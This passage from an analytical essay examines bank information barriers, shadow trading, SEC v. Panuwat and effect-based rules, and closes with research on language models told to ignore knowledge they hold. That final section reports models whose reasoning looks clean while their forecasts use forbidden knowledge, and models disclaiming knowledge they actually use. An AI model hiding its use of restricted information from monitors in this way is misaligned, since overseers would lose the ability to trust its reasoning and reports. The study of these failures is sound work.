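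Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected to removing the chaperones. He cited an analyst who had improperly sought business from a company that was planning to sell shares to the public in 2014. FINRA's chief executive replied that this example supports removing them (Cook, in *Time to Move On*). The analyst worked for a firm outside the settlement, but analysts at several firms inside it broke the rules over the same share sale despite the chaperoning rule. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, and a single episode cannot show how many improper conversations the chaperones prevented. But the episode suggests that supervising conversations is not enough when analysts still have a reason to please the bankers.

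### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

These cases don't show how often barriers fail, because the SEC may not catch every failure. Ten cases among 1,000 barriers would mean a failure rate of 1 per cent if the SEC caught every failure, but 20 per cent if it caught only one in 20.

Virtu's case complicates the count further, because the SEC could charge the firm for a weak barrier without showing that any trader had exploited it. The number of cases also depends on regulators' priorities. The National Law Review notes that under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC has often preferred traditional fraud cases to technical violations. A fall in the number of barrier cases might therefore be poor evidence that the barriers had improved. To estimate how much information crosses them, researchers have to look at trades that no regulator singled out.

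### Trades that follow the loans

Banks learn a lot about the companies they lend to. If that information reaches the people in the same financial group who trade shares, their trades in borrowers' shares should be unusually successful.

*Information flows within financial conglomerates* (Massa and Rehman, 2008) compared mutual funds in the same financial group as a bank with unaffiliated funds. After a bank made a loan, its affiliated funds increased their stakes in the borrower far more than unaffiliated funds did. They also tended to buy shares in borrowers that later did well and sell shares in those that later did badly. This happened mainly in funds near the lending bank, and mostly in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman concluded that information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintances. Local knowledge could also explain the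 pattern if the banks mostly lent to nearby companies.

By contrast, *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little evidence that investment banks' clients exploited what the banks knew from advising on takeovers, selling new shares or lending. The study used broker-level records of trades in the United States between 1997 and 2002. Griffin and colleagues argued that their result cast doubt on earlier studies based on less detailed data, typically American institutions' quarterly reports of their holdings. A quarterly report can show that a fund bought a share, but not whether it bought before or after an announcement.

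That objection does not apply to the most detailed evidence of leakage. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026) combined Germany's register of large loans with the trades that banks had to report to BaFin, the German financial regulator, between 2012 and 2017. Their sample contains 47 banks, 618 listed companies and nearly 40,000 corporate events, from earnings reports to takeovers. They counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if it was its largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans. German banks could lawfully trade their borrowers' shares for their own profit only if information barriers kept the traders from learning what the lending staff knew.

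Haselmann and colleagues measured what each bank bought and sold in the two weeks before each event. They compared different banks' trades in the same company before the same news, and each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry. Before unscheduled good news about earnings or dividends, relationship banks bought an extra 0.002 per cent of the borrower's shares, or 1,000 shares in a company with 50 million. Before unscheduled bad news, they sold about a third as much.

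The direction of the trades is easier to interpret. A bank that traded at random would have a 50 per cent chance of trading in the right direction before the news and a 50 per cent chance of reversing the trade afterwards, so it would look well informed 25 per cent of the time. Haselmann and colleagues found that, around unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2 per cent, banks without a lending relationship looked well informed in 25.8 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. A lending relationship raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points.

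Relationship banks also made about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading another company's. When the researchers compared the same bank's trades in the same company during and outside the lending relationship, the estimate doubled to about €800,000, although it was less statistically certain. The average relationship bank had 11 such borrowers at a time, so at €400,000 each, it would have made an extra €4.4 million a quarter. Where they had no lending relationship, the banks made no money on average from their trading.

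The German and American results conflict less than they seem to. Griffin and colleagues mainly looked for tips to clients, whereas Haselmann and colleagues studied banks that traded for their own profit. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Volcker Rule has banned most such trading at American banks with insured deposits. German companies also traditionally have close ties with their main lender, or Hausbank.

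### Expertise as an alternative explanation

High returns alone cannot prove that a barrier leaked. Researchers usually measure an abnormal return, the amount by which an investment beats a benchmark such as a stock market index. A bank's shares in its borrowers could beat the benchmark because the bank lends to companies in industries its traders already understand, because the benchmark is a poor match for those companies' risks, or by luck.

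In the German data, a portfolio of a bank's shares in its borrowers beat its other shares by 4.5 to 6.1 per cent a year. Haselmann and colleagues treated this as only a first indication of a leak, so they looked for patterns that a leak would produce but expertise would not.

One test used the loan dates to distinguish traders' expertise from access to confidential reports. Expertise should develop before a company becomes a client and persist after it leaves, but a borrower stops sending confidential reports when the lending ends. The banks traded successfully before surprising good news only while they were lending to the company. In another comparison, of the same bank and borrower over time, the effect was about three times larger in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank had recently collected new information.

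Another test covered events, such as mergers, that involved both a borrower and an unrelated company. The bank's trades in the unrelated company were about 20 percentage points more likely to look well informed before these events. The bank showed no special skill before the same company's other events.

Haselmann and colleagues say that these tests all but rule out expertise. The tests leave some room for another explanation: a bank's traders may pay more attention to a company while it is a client. Unlike expertise, that attention could end as soon as the loan does. But it is hard to see how attention to public news alone would help traders predict surprises better than they predict scheduled announcements, and a leak also fits the new-loan result better.

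Even a convincing statistical pattern does not show who passed on the information or which trades depended on it. A swap test can show the latter. A study that finds no abnormal returns doesn't prove that a barrier worked, since traders may have used the information badly or traded in markets the researchers did not examine.

### Small trades before moderate news

Traders who know they are breaking a rule have a reason to make their trades look ordinary. Haselmann and colleagues found several signs of this. Relationship banks built their well-timed positions through many small trades instead of a few large ones. Individual banks changed how they traded a company's shares when they began or stopped lending to it.

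The banks also had no apparent advantage before news that moved a share price by more than 10 per cent. Almost all the insider trading cases that BaFin disclosed between 2012 and 2017 involved larger movements than that. If the researchers are right about the leaks, the regulator's cases mostly involved the kind of news on which these banks were not using their information. An estimate of leakage based on those cases would have missed most of the pattern in the trading data.

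Other traders seem to have been suspicious of relationship banks. In private, or "over-the-counter", trades, each side knows who the other is, while trading on an exchange is anonymous. Relationship banks paid more for a borrower's shares over the counter than on an exchange, relative to what other banks paid at almost the same time. The difference was about one cent a share, more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before large good news, the banks bought their borrowers' shares on exchanges more often.

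None of this proves intent, since dividing a large order into small ones is also a normal way to avoid moving the price. But it is harder to explain why a bank would change its methods for one company just as it gained access to that company's confidential information.

### Risk managers above the wall

German banking rules require risk managers to collect information from the whole bank, including lending and trading, so that they can judge how much the bank could lose if a borrower failed. Risk managers may not pass confidential information to traders, but they set the limits within which the traders work.

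Suppose a bank's trading desk has bet €10 million that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending department learns that the borrower is about to announce excellent results. A risk manager who knows both facts can see that the bank is about to lose money. If the manager reduces the desk's limit, the traders have to buy back shares before the announcement. The confidential results have then changed the bank's trading, even though the traders may never hear about them.

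Haselmann and colleagues could not observe the limits, so they looked at what banks did with their existing positions. Before unscheduled good news about a borrower, banks that had bet against its shares bought large amounts of them, reducing or closing those bets. Before bad news, banks that owned the shares sold them. The researchers found no significant sign that banks made new bets against borrowers before bad news, as one would expect if the banks were trying to reduce exposure.

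However, risk limits cannot easily explain why banks that already owned a borrower's shares also bought more before good news. A lower limit might force a desk to close a losing position, but it would not give the desk a reason to enlarge a winning one. Direct conversations remain a plausible explanation, especially as some banks hold meetings that staff from both sides of the barrier attend.

An AI agent could easily take on the risk manager's role. It might read the loan files, calculate a limit for each company and send only the limit to the trading desk. A limit that changed with the loan file would violate noninterference. Even a loyal, well-designed agent could cause this violation, because a limit that ignored the loan file would be a worse measure of the bank's risk. The bank could reveal less by changing limits on a fixed schedule or in large steps, but it would then respond more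 slowly to real danger.

### Human motives and an agent's objectives

Shared passwords and jobs that straddle a barrier would cause similar problems for people and AI agents. Poor documentation could be easier to fix for agents, because software can record every file they open and every message they send. But a firm would have to decide to keep those records. They would contain the same secrets as the files, so the people who review them would need to be allowed to see information from both sides of the barrier.

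Other causes depend more on human motives. Analysts in the dot-com era had careers to protect, and the funds that Massa and Rehman studied may have benefited from friendships with bankers. An agent has no bonus or friendships with bankers, but a firm can recreate the analysts' conflict by accident if it trains or selects a research agent based on how much banking business follows the agent's reports. The equivalent of Rule 2241's ban on paying analysts for such business is to leave banking revenue out of the measure the firm uses to judge the agent's research.

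Fear of prison may also keep a trader from using a tip, which could explain Griffin and colleagues' findings if clients received tips and did not use them. An agent has no such fear, although its instructions or training may discourage the same trades. Investigators could not infer an agent's motives from its orders, as Haselmann and colleagues tried to do with the banks. If a firm told an agent to buy shares as cheaply as possible, the agent would probably split a large purchase into many small ones whether or not it had anything to hide.

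## What market data show about substitute trades

Haselmann and colleagues looked mainly at how banks traded the shares of companies they lent to. A trader who avoided those shares and bought a competitor's instead would barely have shown up in their results. To find substitute trades, researchers have to work out which other companies' share prices the secret information would affect, then check whether anyone traded those shares before the information became public.

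### When a linked company's shares pay

*Substitutes for Insider Trading* (Ayres and Bankman, 2001) describes four kinds of company whose shares an insider might trade instead of their own company's: suppliers, customers, competitors, and makers of complementary products, such as software for personal computers. Shares of all four kinds can rise or fall on the insider's news. If the chip maker Intel learns that demand for computers is stronger than expected, its customers' shares should rise with its own. If it learns that a new computer maker is about to enter the market, the news is good for Intel, which will gain bargaining power, but probably bad for its existing customers.

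An outsider who averages over both kinds of news will see only a weak link between Intel and its customers. The link is much stronger for an insider, who knows which kind is coming. Ayres and Bankman cite a study of company earnings that fits this. When a company's earnings rose, its competitors' shares tended to rise if the cause was unexpectedly high sales and to fall if it was unexpectedly low costs.

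On 10 November 1998, Intel reported higher demand than investors expected. Its shares rose by about 5 per cent the next day. The shares of eleven other companies in a semiconductor index rose by 5.24 per cent on average, which added almost $4.45 billion to their combined value. An Intel insider who bought shares in all eleven before the report would have earned about as much per dollar as one who illegally bought Intel shares.

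A very large buyer could not have earned that much, because its purchases would have pushed up prices. Ayres and Bankman estimated what Intel itself could have made under three assumptions about how the market would respond.

| How much the buyer can buy | Money needed | Profit | Share of the $4.45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of normal daily trading for ten days, with no effect on prices | $2.1 billion | $127 million | 2.8% |
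| 2% of each company, with no effect on prices | $1.4 billion | $89 million | 2.0% |
| As much as it likes, until prices reach their true value | $10.7 billion | $778 million | 17.5% |

Intel had about $2 billion in cash at the time, so even the smaller purchases would have used most of it. This limit would hardly affect the bank's agent. To make the $120,000 it could have made from the takeover target's shares, the agent would have needed about $2.3 million of shares in the eleven companies, far too little to move their prices.

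A substitute trade can pay more than the forbidden one. *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* (Enriques, Lee and Romano, 2025) gives the example of Apple, whose shares fell by 10 per cent when it lowered its revenue forecast. Shares in AMS, which made light sensors for smartphones, fell by more than 20 per cent, because a moderate loss for a large customer can be a disaster for a small supplier. These are one day's prices, chosen because the link was obvious afterwards, so they cannot show how often substitutes work this well.

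Ayres and Bankman had little direct evidence of substitute trades. The nineteenth-century industrialist Jay Gould bet against the shares of Western Union whenever he founded a telegraph company to compete with it. In 1974 Polaroid's shares fell from about $80 to $70 when Kodak announced it would enter the instant camera market. Four months earlier, the Chicago options exchange had restricted trading in Polaroid options because so many traders had bet that the price would fall. Ayres and Bankman guessed that junior employees often made substitute trades, but that companies did not make them on a large scale.

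### Trades that come before the news

Mehta, Reeb and Zhao tested this in *Shadow Trading*, using American data from 1997 to 2011. They matched each company about to release news with its publicly traded suppliers, customers and competitors. They measured three things that tend to change when somebody trades on private information: short sales (sales of borrowed shares, which profit the seller if the price falls), the amount of option trading relative to share trading, and the balance between buy and sell orders.

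Companies in the same industry often report earnings in the same weeks, which could create a false link. Mehta and colleagues therefore dropped every case in which the linked company, or any of its other partners or competitors, reported within 30 days of the news. In the remaining cases, informed trading in the linked company was 6.4 to 19.2 per cent higher before earnings surprises that were one standard deviation larger. The study also found smaller increases among business partners before mergers (3.1 to 12 per cent) and new products (4 to 10.5 per cent).

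They estimated that a single episode of shadow trading made a profit of between $139,400 and $678,000. For comparison, they cite a review of 465 SEC insider trading cases in which half the defendants made less than $60,000, but the average was about $1 million.

These patterns do not identify the traders. Skilled analysts might have predicted a company's earnings from public data and then legally traded shares in its suppliers. Mehta and colleagues reasoned that a highly publicised SEC case against ordinary insider trading would give insiders, but not analysts, a reason to switch to linked companies. In the three months after such cases, informed trading in linked companies was 5.1 to 36.1 per cent higher than in the three months before. Ordinary insider trading fell over the same period.

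This is the best evidence that people replace a forbidden trade when it becomes more dangerous. According to Enriques and colleagues, a later study by Deuskar, Khatri and Sunder also found that informed trading appears in the shares of similar companies when rules on trading one's own company become strict. But neither result shows how much of the lost profit people recovered. A 20 per cent rise in trading of a supplier's options could replace most of an insider's usual gain or a small part of it.

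Mehta and colleagues also used changes in employment law. Some American states let a company stop employees who know its trade secrets from joining a competitor, and several adopted or abandoned this doctrine during the period. These changes affected what insiders stood to gain or lose from their next job, but not how analysts did their research. In the following year, informed trading in linked companies changed by 8.6 to 20 per cent more in the affected group than in the comparison group.

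Employers' rules also seem to affect shadow trading. Of 267 corporate codes of conduct that Mehta and colleagues read, 53 per cent forbade employees to use private information to trade the shares of business partners or competitors, while the rest expressly covered only the employer's shares. Shadow trading was significantly lower at the companies with the wider ban. The ban may not explain the whole difference, because careful companies may be more likely both to write such a ban and to hire people who would obey it.

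European law already has a wider ban, because it counts as inside information anything that would significantly affect the price of the security being traded, whichever company the information comes from. Enriques and colleagues searched British cases up to August 2024 and surveyed specialists in Britain and the EU, but found no case in which a regulator had enforced this ban against shadow trading. Of their 24 respondents, 23 knew of no case, and the other said they did but gave no details. The ban has covered every linked share for decades, but no one has shown that a regulator can apply it that widely.

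### SEC v. Panuwat

American regulators have taken one such case to trial. Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a cancer drug company, and in the summer of 2016 he was helping it find a buyer. On 18 August the chief executive emailed him and twelve other employees to say that the likely buyer, Pfizer, wanted to complete the deal that weekend at a stated price. Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) describes what followed.

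Seven minutes after the email, Panuwat began buying call options on Incyte, another cancer drug company. He spent $117,000, about half his annual salary, on options at three strike prices. His purchases made up 70 to 84 per cent of that day's trading in each. Medivation announced the deal on 22 August, and Incyte's shares rose 7.7 per cent. Two days later Panuwat started selling his options, for $240,000 in all.

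Incyte was neither a competitor nor a business partner of Medivation. The SEC argued that few medium-sized cancer drug companies were left to buy, so a high price for Medivation would make Incyte more attractive to the losing bidders. Medivation's bankers had included Incyte on a list of comparable companies, and Panuwat had received the list.

Panuwat testified that he would probably have made the same trades without the email. He said a Goldman Sachs report in July had recommended Incyte options, and he wanted to reinvest earlier gains to reduce his taxes. He had not mentioned either reason to SEC investigators, and in an earlier deposition he had said he could not remember why he bought the options. In April 2024, after an eight-day trial, the jury found him liable in a little more than two hours. The judge held that the jury could infer that he had used the information from the seven-minute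 gap and from how much the trades differed from his usual ones.

In September 2024 the judge imposed the maximum penalty, $321,197.40, three times the SEC's estimate of Panuwat's profit. He refused to ban Panuwat from serving as an officer or director of a public company because he did not want to damage Panuwat's career permanently.

The prices from this case allow an unusually good comparison of substitutes. Medivation's own shares rose by 20 per cent, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. Wilson, MacKay and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*, calculate that Incyte beat a fund of biotechnology shares by 5.04 percentage points that day, which implies that the fund rose by about 2.7 per cent. The table shows roughly how much money a trader would have needed to make $120,000 by each route.

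| What the insider buys | Gain | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medivation shares | 20% | $600,000 |
| Incyte shares | 7.7% | $1.6 million |
| The biotechnology fund | 2.7% | $4.5 million |
| Incyte options (Panuwat's trade) | 105% | $117,000 |

A dollar in Incyte's shares earned about 39 per cent of what it would have earned in the forbidden trade, and a dollar in the fund earned about 13 per cent. Options on Incyte earned more per dollar than the forbidden trade would have, although Panuwat would have lost most or all of the $117,000 if the deal had collapsed. Economists now also use the term shadow trading for purchases of funds that hold the target or similar companies. Of these substitutes, a fund earns the least, but trades in it are the hardest to notice. Panuwat's orders made up most of the day's trading in his options, whereas a $4.5 million trade in a popular fund could go unnoticed.

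### What the appeal turns on

Panuwat's appeal depends largely on one sentence in Medivation's insider trading policy. The sentence barred employees from using inside information to trade the shares of "another publicly-traded company". The word "including" came next, followed by a list of competitors, suppliers, customers and other business partners. The trial judge read the list as examples, so the ban covered every public company. Panuwat reads the list as complete, which would leave Incyte out. A bank could create the same ambiguity when it writes instructions for an AI agent.

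The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June 2026, and the judges doubted both sides, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and its argument "very fuzzy". The SEC also argues that employees owe their employer a general duty not to profit from its secrets, whatever the policy says, and VanDyke asked repeatedly whether the duty or the policy should prevail if they conflict. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was harder on Panuwat. She thought the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing" and suggested that the verdict could stand despite a faulty jury instruction if there was any evidence that the two companies competed.

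VanDyke also said the case would need a new trial if the jury had been given a legally incorrect basis for its verdict. Akin Gump concludes that a new trial is the most Panuwat can realistically hope for. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

Critics of the verdict object that it makes federal liability depend on how each employer words its policy. The Regulatory Review also quotes the lawyers J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence, who argue that the theory discourages insiders from trading anything in their own industry and so makes prices less accurate. If the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict, it would be the first appeals court to accept the theory.

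### Picking the linked company in advance

Most people do not seem to think of trading a linked company. Enriques and colleagues gave 200 American private investors three imaginary pieces of inside information, one of them based on the Medivation deal, and asked how someone could profit from each. They told the investors to ignore law and ethics, and offered $10 for the best answers. Across the three cases, 124 investors proposed trading the company the news was about each time, and only one proposed trading a linked company each time. An AI agent that searches thousands of securities for the best return does not need to think of linked companies first, but it still has to predict which shares will move.

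Wilson and colleagues tested whether a language model could find those shares from public documents. They chose 30 takeovers between 2013 and 2023, including ten of drug companies. For each, they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the section of the target's annual report in which managers discuss the business, and asked it to name ten similar companies. In a separate step, the model read the same section of those companies' reports and scored their similarity to the target. The researchers then compared the scores with how much each company's shares outperformed a fund for its industry on the day the takeover was announced.

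If the SEC's theory holds generally, the most similar companies should gain the most. Wilson and colleagues judged that 14 takeovers supported this, 12 contradicted it and four were unclear. They assigned these labels after seeing the returns, so they also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the most similar companies always gain the most and 0 if similarity makes no difference. Across 217 companies, the correlation was 0.07. When they randomly shuffled the returns among the companies in each takeover, 37 per cent of shuffles gave a correlation at least that far from zero.

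The average correlation per takeover was 0.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.18, which excludes a moderate or strong link between this model's scores and the day's returns. In the Medivation case, the model ranked Incyte third, but its training data may have included a report on a famous lawsuit. Puma Biotechnology, which it ranked ninth, did better than Incyte.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to list the forbidden shares in advance. Wilson and colleagues argue that a law is unfair if an insider cannot tell beforehand which trades it forbids. They point out that the SEC called Incyte a "mid-cap" company although its shares were worth $14.3 billion, above the usual $10 billion limit for that label. A compliance department would have the same difficulty deciding which linked companies to add to its restricted list.

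The result is less informative about whether an agent could profit. The model ranked ten companies that it had already picked as similar, so the test could not show whether those ten did better than companies chosen at random. When the bank BB&T agreed to merge with its competitor SunTrust in 2019, shares in all the similar banks rose, because investors took the deal as a sign that regulators would allow large mergers. Wilson and colleagues count this as a contradiction because the most similar banks did not rise the most, but an agent that had bought shares in all the similar banks would have made money.

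They also subtracted an industry fund's return from every company's return. This is standard practice, but it removes any gain the whole industry shares, which an agent can profit from as easily as the rest.

The researchers acknowledge several other gaps. They scored each takeover once, with one model, and did not compare its scores with those from simpler methods such as industry codes. They also cannot tell from their results whether the model read the reports badly, the reports lacked the relevant facts, or single-day share prices were too noisy for anything to predict.

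A more capable agent would help only with the first of these. But an agent inside a bank would have more than annual reports to work from. It could check how competitors' shares moved after earlier takeovers, and the deal file might well name the other companies the client had considered buying. Panuwat got this kind of information from the bankers' list. Nobody has run the test with such files, so it is unclear how much they would improve the agent's choices.

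### The 2008 ban on short selling

From September until 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short sales of the shares of nearly 800 financial companies. Options offered an obvious way round the ban, because a trader can copy a short sale by selling a call and buying a put. If options were a perfect substitute, traders who expected bank shares to fall would have moved to the options market.

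Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012), in *Do Option Markets Undo Restrictions on Short Sales?*, compared options on the banned shares with options on other shares. Trading in options on the banned shares fell instead of rising, and it became more expensive. Battalio and Schultz (2011), in *Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for these options widened sharply. The price of a synthetic share, built from options, fell below the price of the actual share. If the actual share cost $100 and the synthetic one $98, a trader who sold the synthetic share would have given up $2 at the start to bet against the stock.

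The reason lies with the dealers who sell puts. They lose money if the share falls, and normally protect themselves by selling the share short. The SEC exempted dealers from the ban so they could keep doing this, but there was confusion about how long the exemption would last. The SEC also withdrew the exemption where a dealer knew that the customer was using the options to create or increase a bet against the company. That condition was an outcome rule, because it covered any contract with the forbidden effect.

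The SEC chose financial companies for the ban because they were in trouble, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed only days earlier, so dealers might have charged more for options on these companies even without the ban. Comparison with other shares removes the crisis's effect on the whole market, but not its additional effect on banks.

Even so, the evidence suggests that a ban can weaken a substitute it doesn't name, if whoever supplies the substitute has to do the forbidden act. The bank's instruction to its AI agent doesn't have this effect, because it stops only that agent from buying the target's shares. Option dealers can still buy them, so a dealer could sell the agent a call on the target, buy shares to hedge, and charge the normal price.

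### Rules written by effect

Two rules in American tax law are meant to identify substitute trades by their effects. Both apply to people who want the benefits of a transaction without paying the tax on it.

In 1997 Congress wrote the constructive-sale rule for investors who locked in their profits without selling. Suppose an investor paid $10 for shares that are now worth $100. She borrows identical shares and sells those, so that any later loss on one set cancels a gain on the other. She now has $100 in cash and no further risk, but still owns her original shares. The rule taxes her $90 gain as if she had sold them.

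The statute names the transactions that trigger this, including short sales, certain swaps, and contracts to deliver the same shares later at a fixed price. It also covers other transactions with substantially the same effect, but only if the Treasury specifies them in regulations. The Treasury issued no such regulations in the following quarter of a century. The rule therefore covered only the named transactions, and investors could rely on collars that left them a little risk. For example, an investor who holds shares at $100 with a put at $90 and a call at $110 can still lose or gain up to $10 a share. Many tax advisers regard a range of about that width as safe.

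Foreign investors owe tax of up to 30 per cent on dividends from American shares. Many avoided it by holding swaps that paid them the value of the dividends, since the tax did not cover payments on swaps. Section 871(m) of the tax code, which Congress passed in 2010, extended the tax to payments on contracts that substitute for shares. Under regulations issued in 2015, a simple contract counts as a substitute if its delta is at least 0.8 when the seller issues it, meaning that its value changes by at least 80 cents when the share price moves by a dollar.

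The threshold applies to each contract, not to the investor's total holding. Someone who wanted the same exposure as 100 shares could buy contracts on 127 shares with a delta of 0.79, since 127 × 0.79 is about 100. The match would hold only for small price changes, because a contract's delta changes with the share price. The regulations also combine contracts that an investor buys in connection with each other, to stop people from splitting one high-delta contract into two low-delta ones. But if each contract has a delta of 0.79 and covers its own shares, the combined delta per share is still 0.79, below the 0.8 threshold.

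Dealers found the test hard to apply, and the tax authorities postponed it several times. In 2024 they put it off until 2027 for contracts with a delta below one. In the meantime the rule covered only contracts that follow the share exactly, which made a close substitute even easier to build.

When such a threshold is in force, contracts just below it can show who is responding to the rule. If sellers issued many contracts with a delta between 0.75 and 0.79 and very few between 0.80 and 0.84, they would probably be designing them to avoid the tax. Contracts on shares that pay no dividends are a useful comparison because there is no tax to avoid. A similar cluster among them would need another explanation, such as a habit of issuing options at round strike prices.

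A cluster would show that the substitute is cheap, since investors would be accepting a slightly worse contract to avoid the tax. The absence of a cluster would be harder to interpret, because investors might have given up or moved to contracts so different that nobody thought to include them in the data.

Unlike a tax authority, a bank that limits how closely its agent's trades may follow a target can change the limit in a simulated market and run the agent again. If the agent's trades cluster just below a limit of 0.8, and then just below 0.7 when the bank lowers the limit, the agent is still seeking the forbidden outcome and taking as much of it as the rule allows. If the trades already below 0.7 stay where they were and the others disappear, the agent probably chose them for other reasons.

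## Tests of language models told not to use what they know

Researchers cannot tell from market data whether someone who knew a secret would have made the same trade without it. They can get closer to an answer with a language model by telling it to ignore information it has and measuring what it does. Most of these experiments come from research on forecasting, not on information barriers.

Testing how well a model forecasts future events can take years. Asking about past events is quicker, but the model probably read about the outcomes during training. Some researchers have therefore imposed a use restriction by telling models to answer as if it were an earlier date.

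### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model had to estimate the probability of "yes" using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions became public before any model's training data ended, so every model had probably read them. The answers to the other 276 became public after every model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

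The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 on events they had probably read about and 0.24 on events they could not have known. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap. The remaining difference of about 0.07 is roughly what a forecaster would gain by always giving the right answer a 59 per cent chance instead of 51 per cent, which would be a valuable advantage for a trader.

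The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars receive so much coverage that models learn the outcomes too thoroughly to set them aside. If so, the business result may not apply to a takeover, because the bid is the most prominent fact in a deal file.

### Leaked knowledge or easier questions

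The two sets contained different questions, so the earlier questions might have been easier. A swap test would avoid this problem, but researchers cannot easily remove one event from what a model learned in training.

Instead, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, before the answers were known, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the turn of the year. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. DeepSeek was not a better forecaster in general, since on questions whose answers neither model could have known, it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

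DeepSeek may have benefited from recent background news as well as from the answers themselves. But the instruction had forbidden both, so either way the model used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

Human forecasters on Metaculus provide another check. In the first two weeks after each question opened, they scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. This difference of 0.011 is far smaller than the gap that remained for the models after the instruction.

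### Clean reasoning and leaking forecasts

A bank might hope to read its AI agent's reasoning to catch it using the deal file. Li and colleagues tested this method by asking the models to reason step by step before answering, then used another model to check the reasoning for references to anything after January 2023. Human reviewers agreed with this checker on 94 per cent of a sample of 36.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their written reasoning was free of forbidden references in 98.8 per cent of cases, against 98.2 per cent for the other six models. Yet they benefited more from forbidden knowledge, with a gap between known and unknown events of 0.097, against 0.067 for the others. When the researchers asked for an answer without written reasoning, the gaps narrowed to 0.086 and 0.064.

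One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were rare, suggested a starting estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and settled on 4 per cent. There was no ceasefire. A careful person might have written the same thing in January 2023, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to the answer, and the leak shows up only in the scores across many questions.

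Li and colleagues think training rewards reasoning models both for following instructions and for being right, so the models learn to build acceptable arguments for answers they remember. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and they differ from the other six in more than their training method.

Planting recognisable text in the restricted material does not reliably show whether a model has used that material either. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a test that put random strings and absurd claims into one AI role's private notes. A second role never repeated them, even when it could see the notes, but the notes' useful content still influenced it. A different test compared how likely the same text was with the original notes and with altered ones. It detected influence in 54.4 per cent of cases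 when the notes were visible and 13.6 per cent when a mask hid them.

### Asking the model what it knows

A model's own account of its knowledge is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test built from 2,226 facts about the American economy, including inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Each possible value appeared twice, once with the statement "I already know the outcome" and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome, so a model had to choose both a value and whether to label it as known or predicted.

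GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the month before the one in question, that figure fell to 1 per cent, but GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. Guessing would have been right about 27 per cent of the time.

For example, GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct figure of $55.51. Forecasting skill cannot explain most of these results. Given the same instruction, GPT-5 was right 83 per cent of the time about the period its training covered and 39 per cent about later months.

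The instruction had a similar effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Their claims of knowledge almost disappeared, but their accuracy stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often after the instruction, but was no more accurate. A bank would therefore learn little by asking its agent to confirm before each trade that it had not relied on the deal file.

### Where the instruction goes and how it is worded

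A developer can put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message, or in the user's message. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that this choice can matter a great deal.

They first tested how much economic data GPT-4o had memorised. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points when recalling past unemployment rates. For the S&P 500 share index, its average error was 0.61 per cent for dates before October 2023, when its training data ended, and about 17 per cent for later dates.

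The researchers then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for economic growth in each quarter. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 per cent in 98 per cent of the later quarters it answered. Its accuracy for quarters before 2010 was almost the same. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and answered 69 per cent of the rest correctly.

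Those refusals suggest that the model can follow the rule, but they do not produce the forecast that a model without the information would have made. Similarly, an agent that refused to trade whenever it knew of a bid would not reproduce the trading decisions of an agent that did not know.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover an ignorant model's forecast from the answers of a model following such an instruction. A wrong answer might mean the model ignored what it knew or pretended not to know, and a correct one might come from skill or memory. Comparing many forecasts, as Li and colleagues did, can still show a leak, but only if the events the model knew about and those it didn't were about equally hard to predict.

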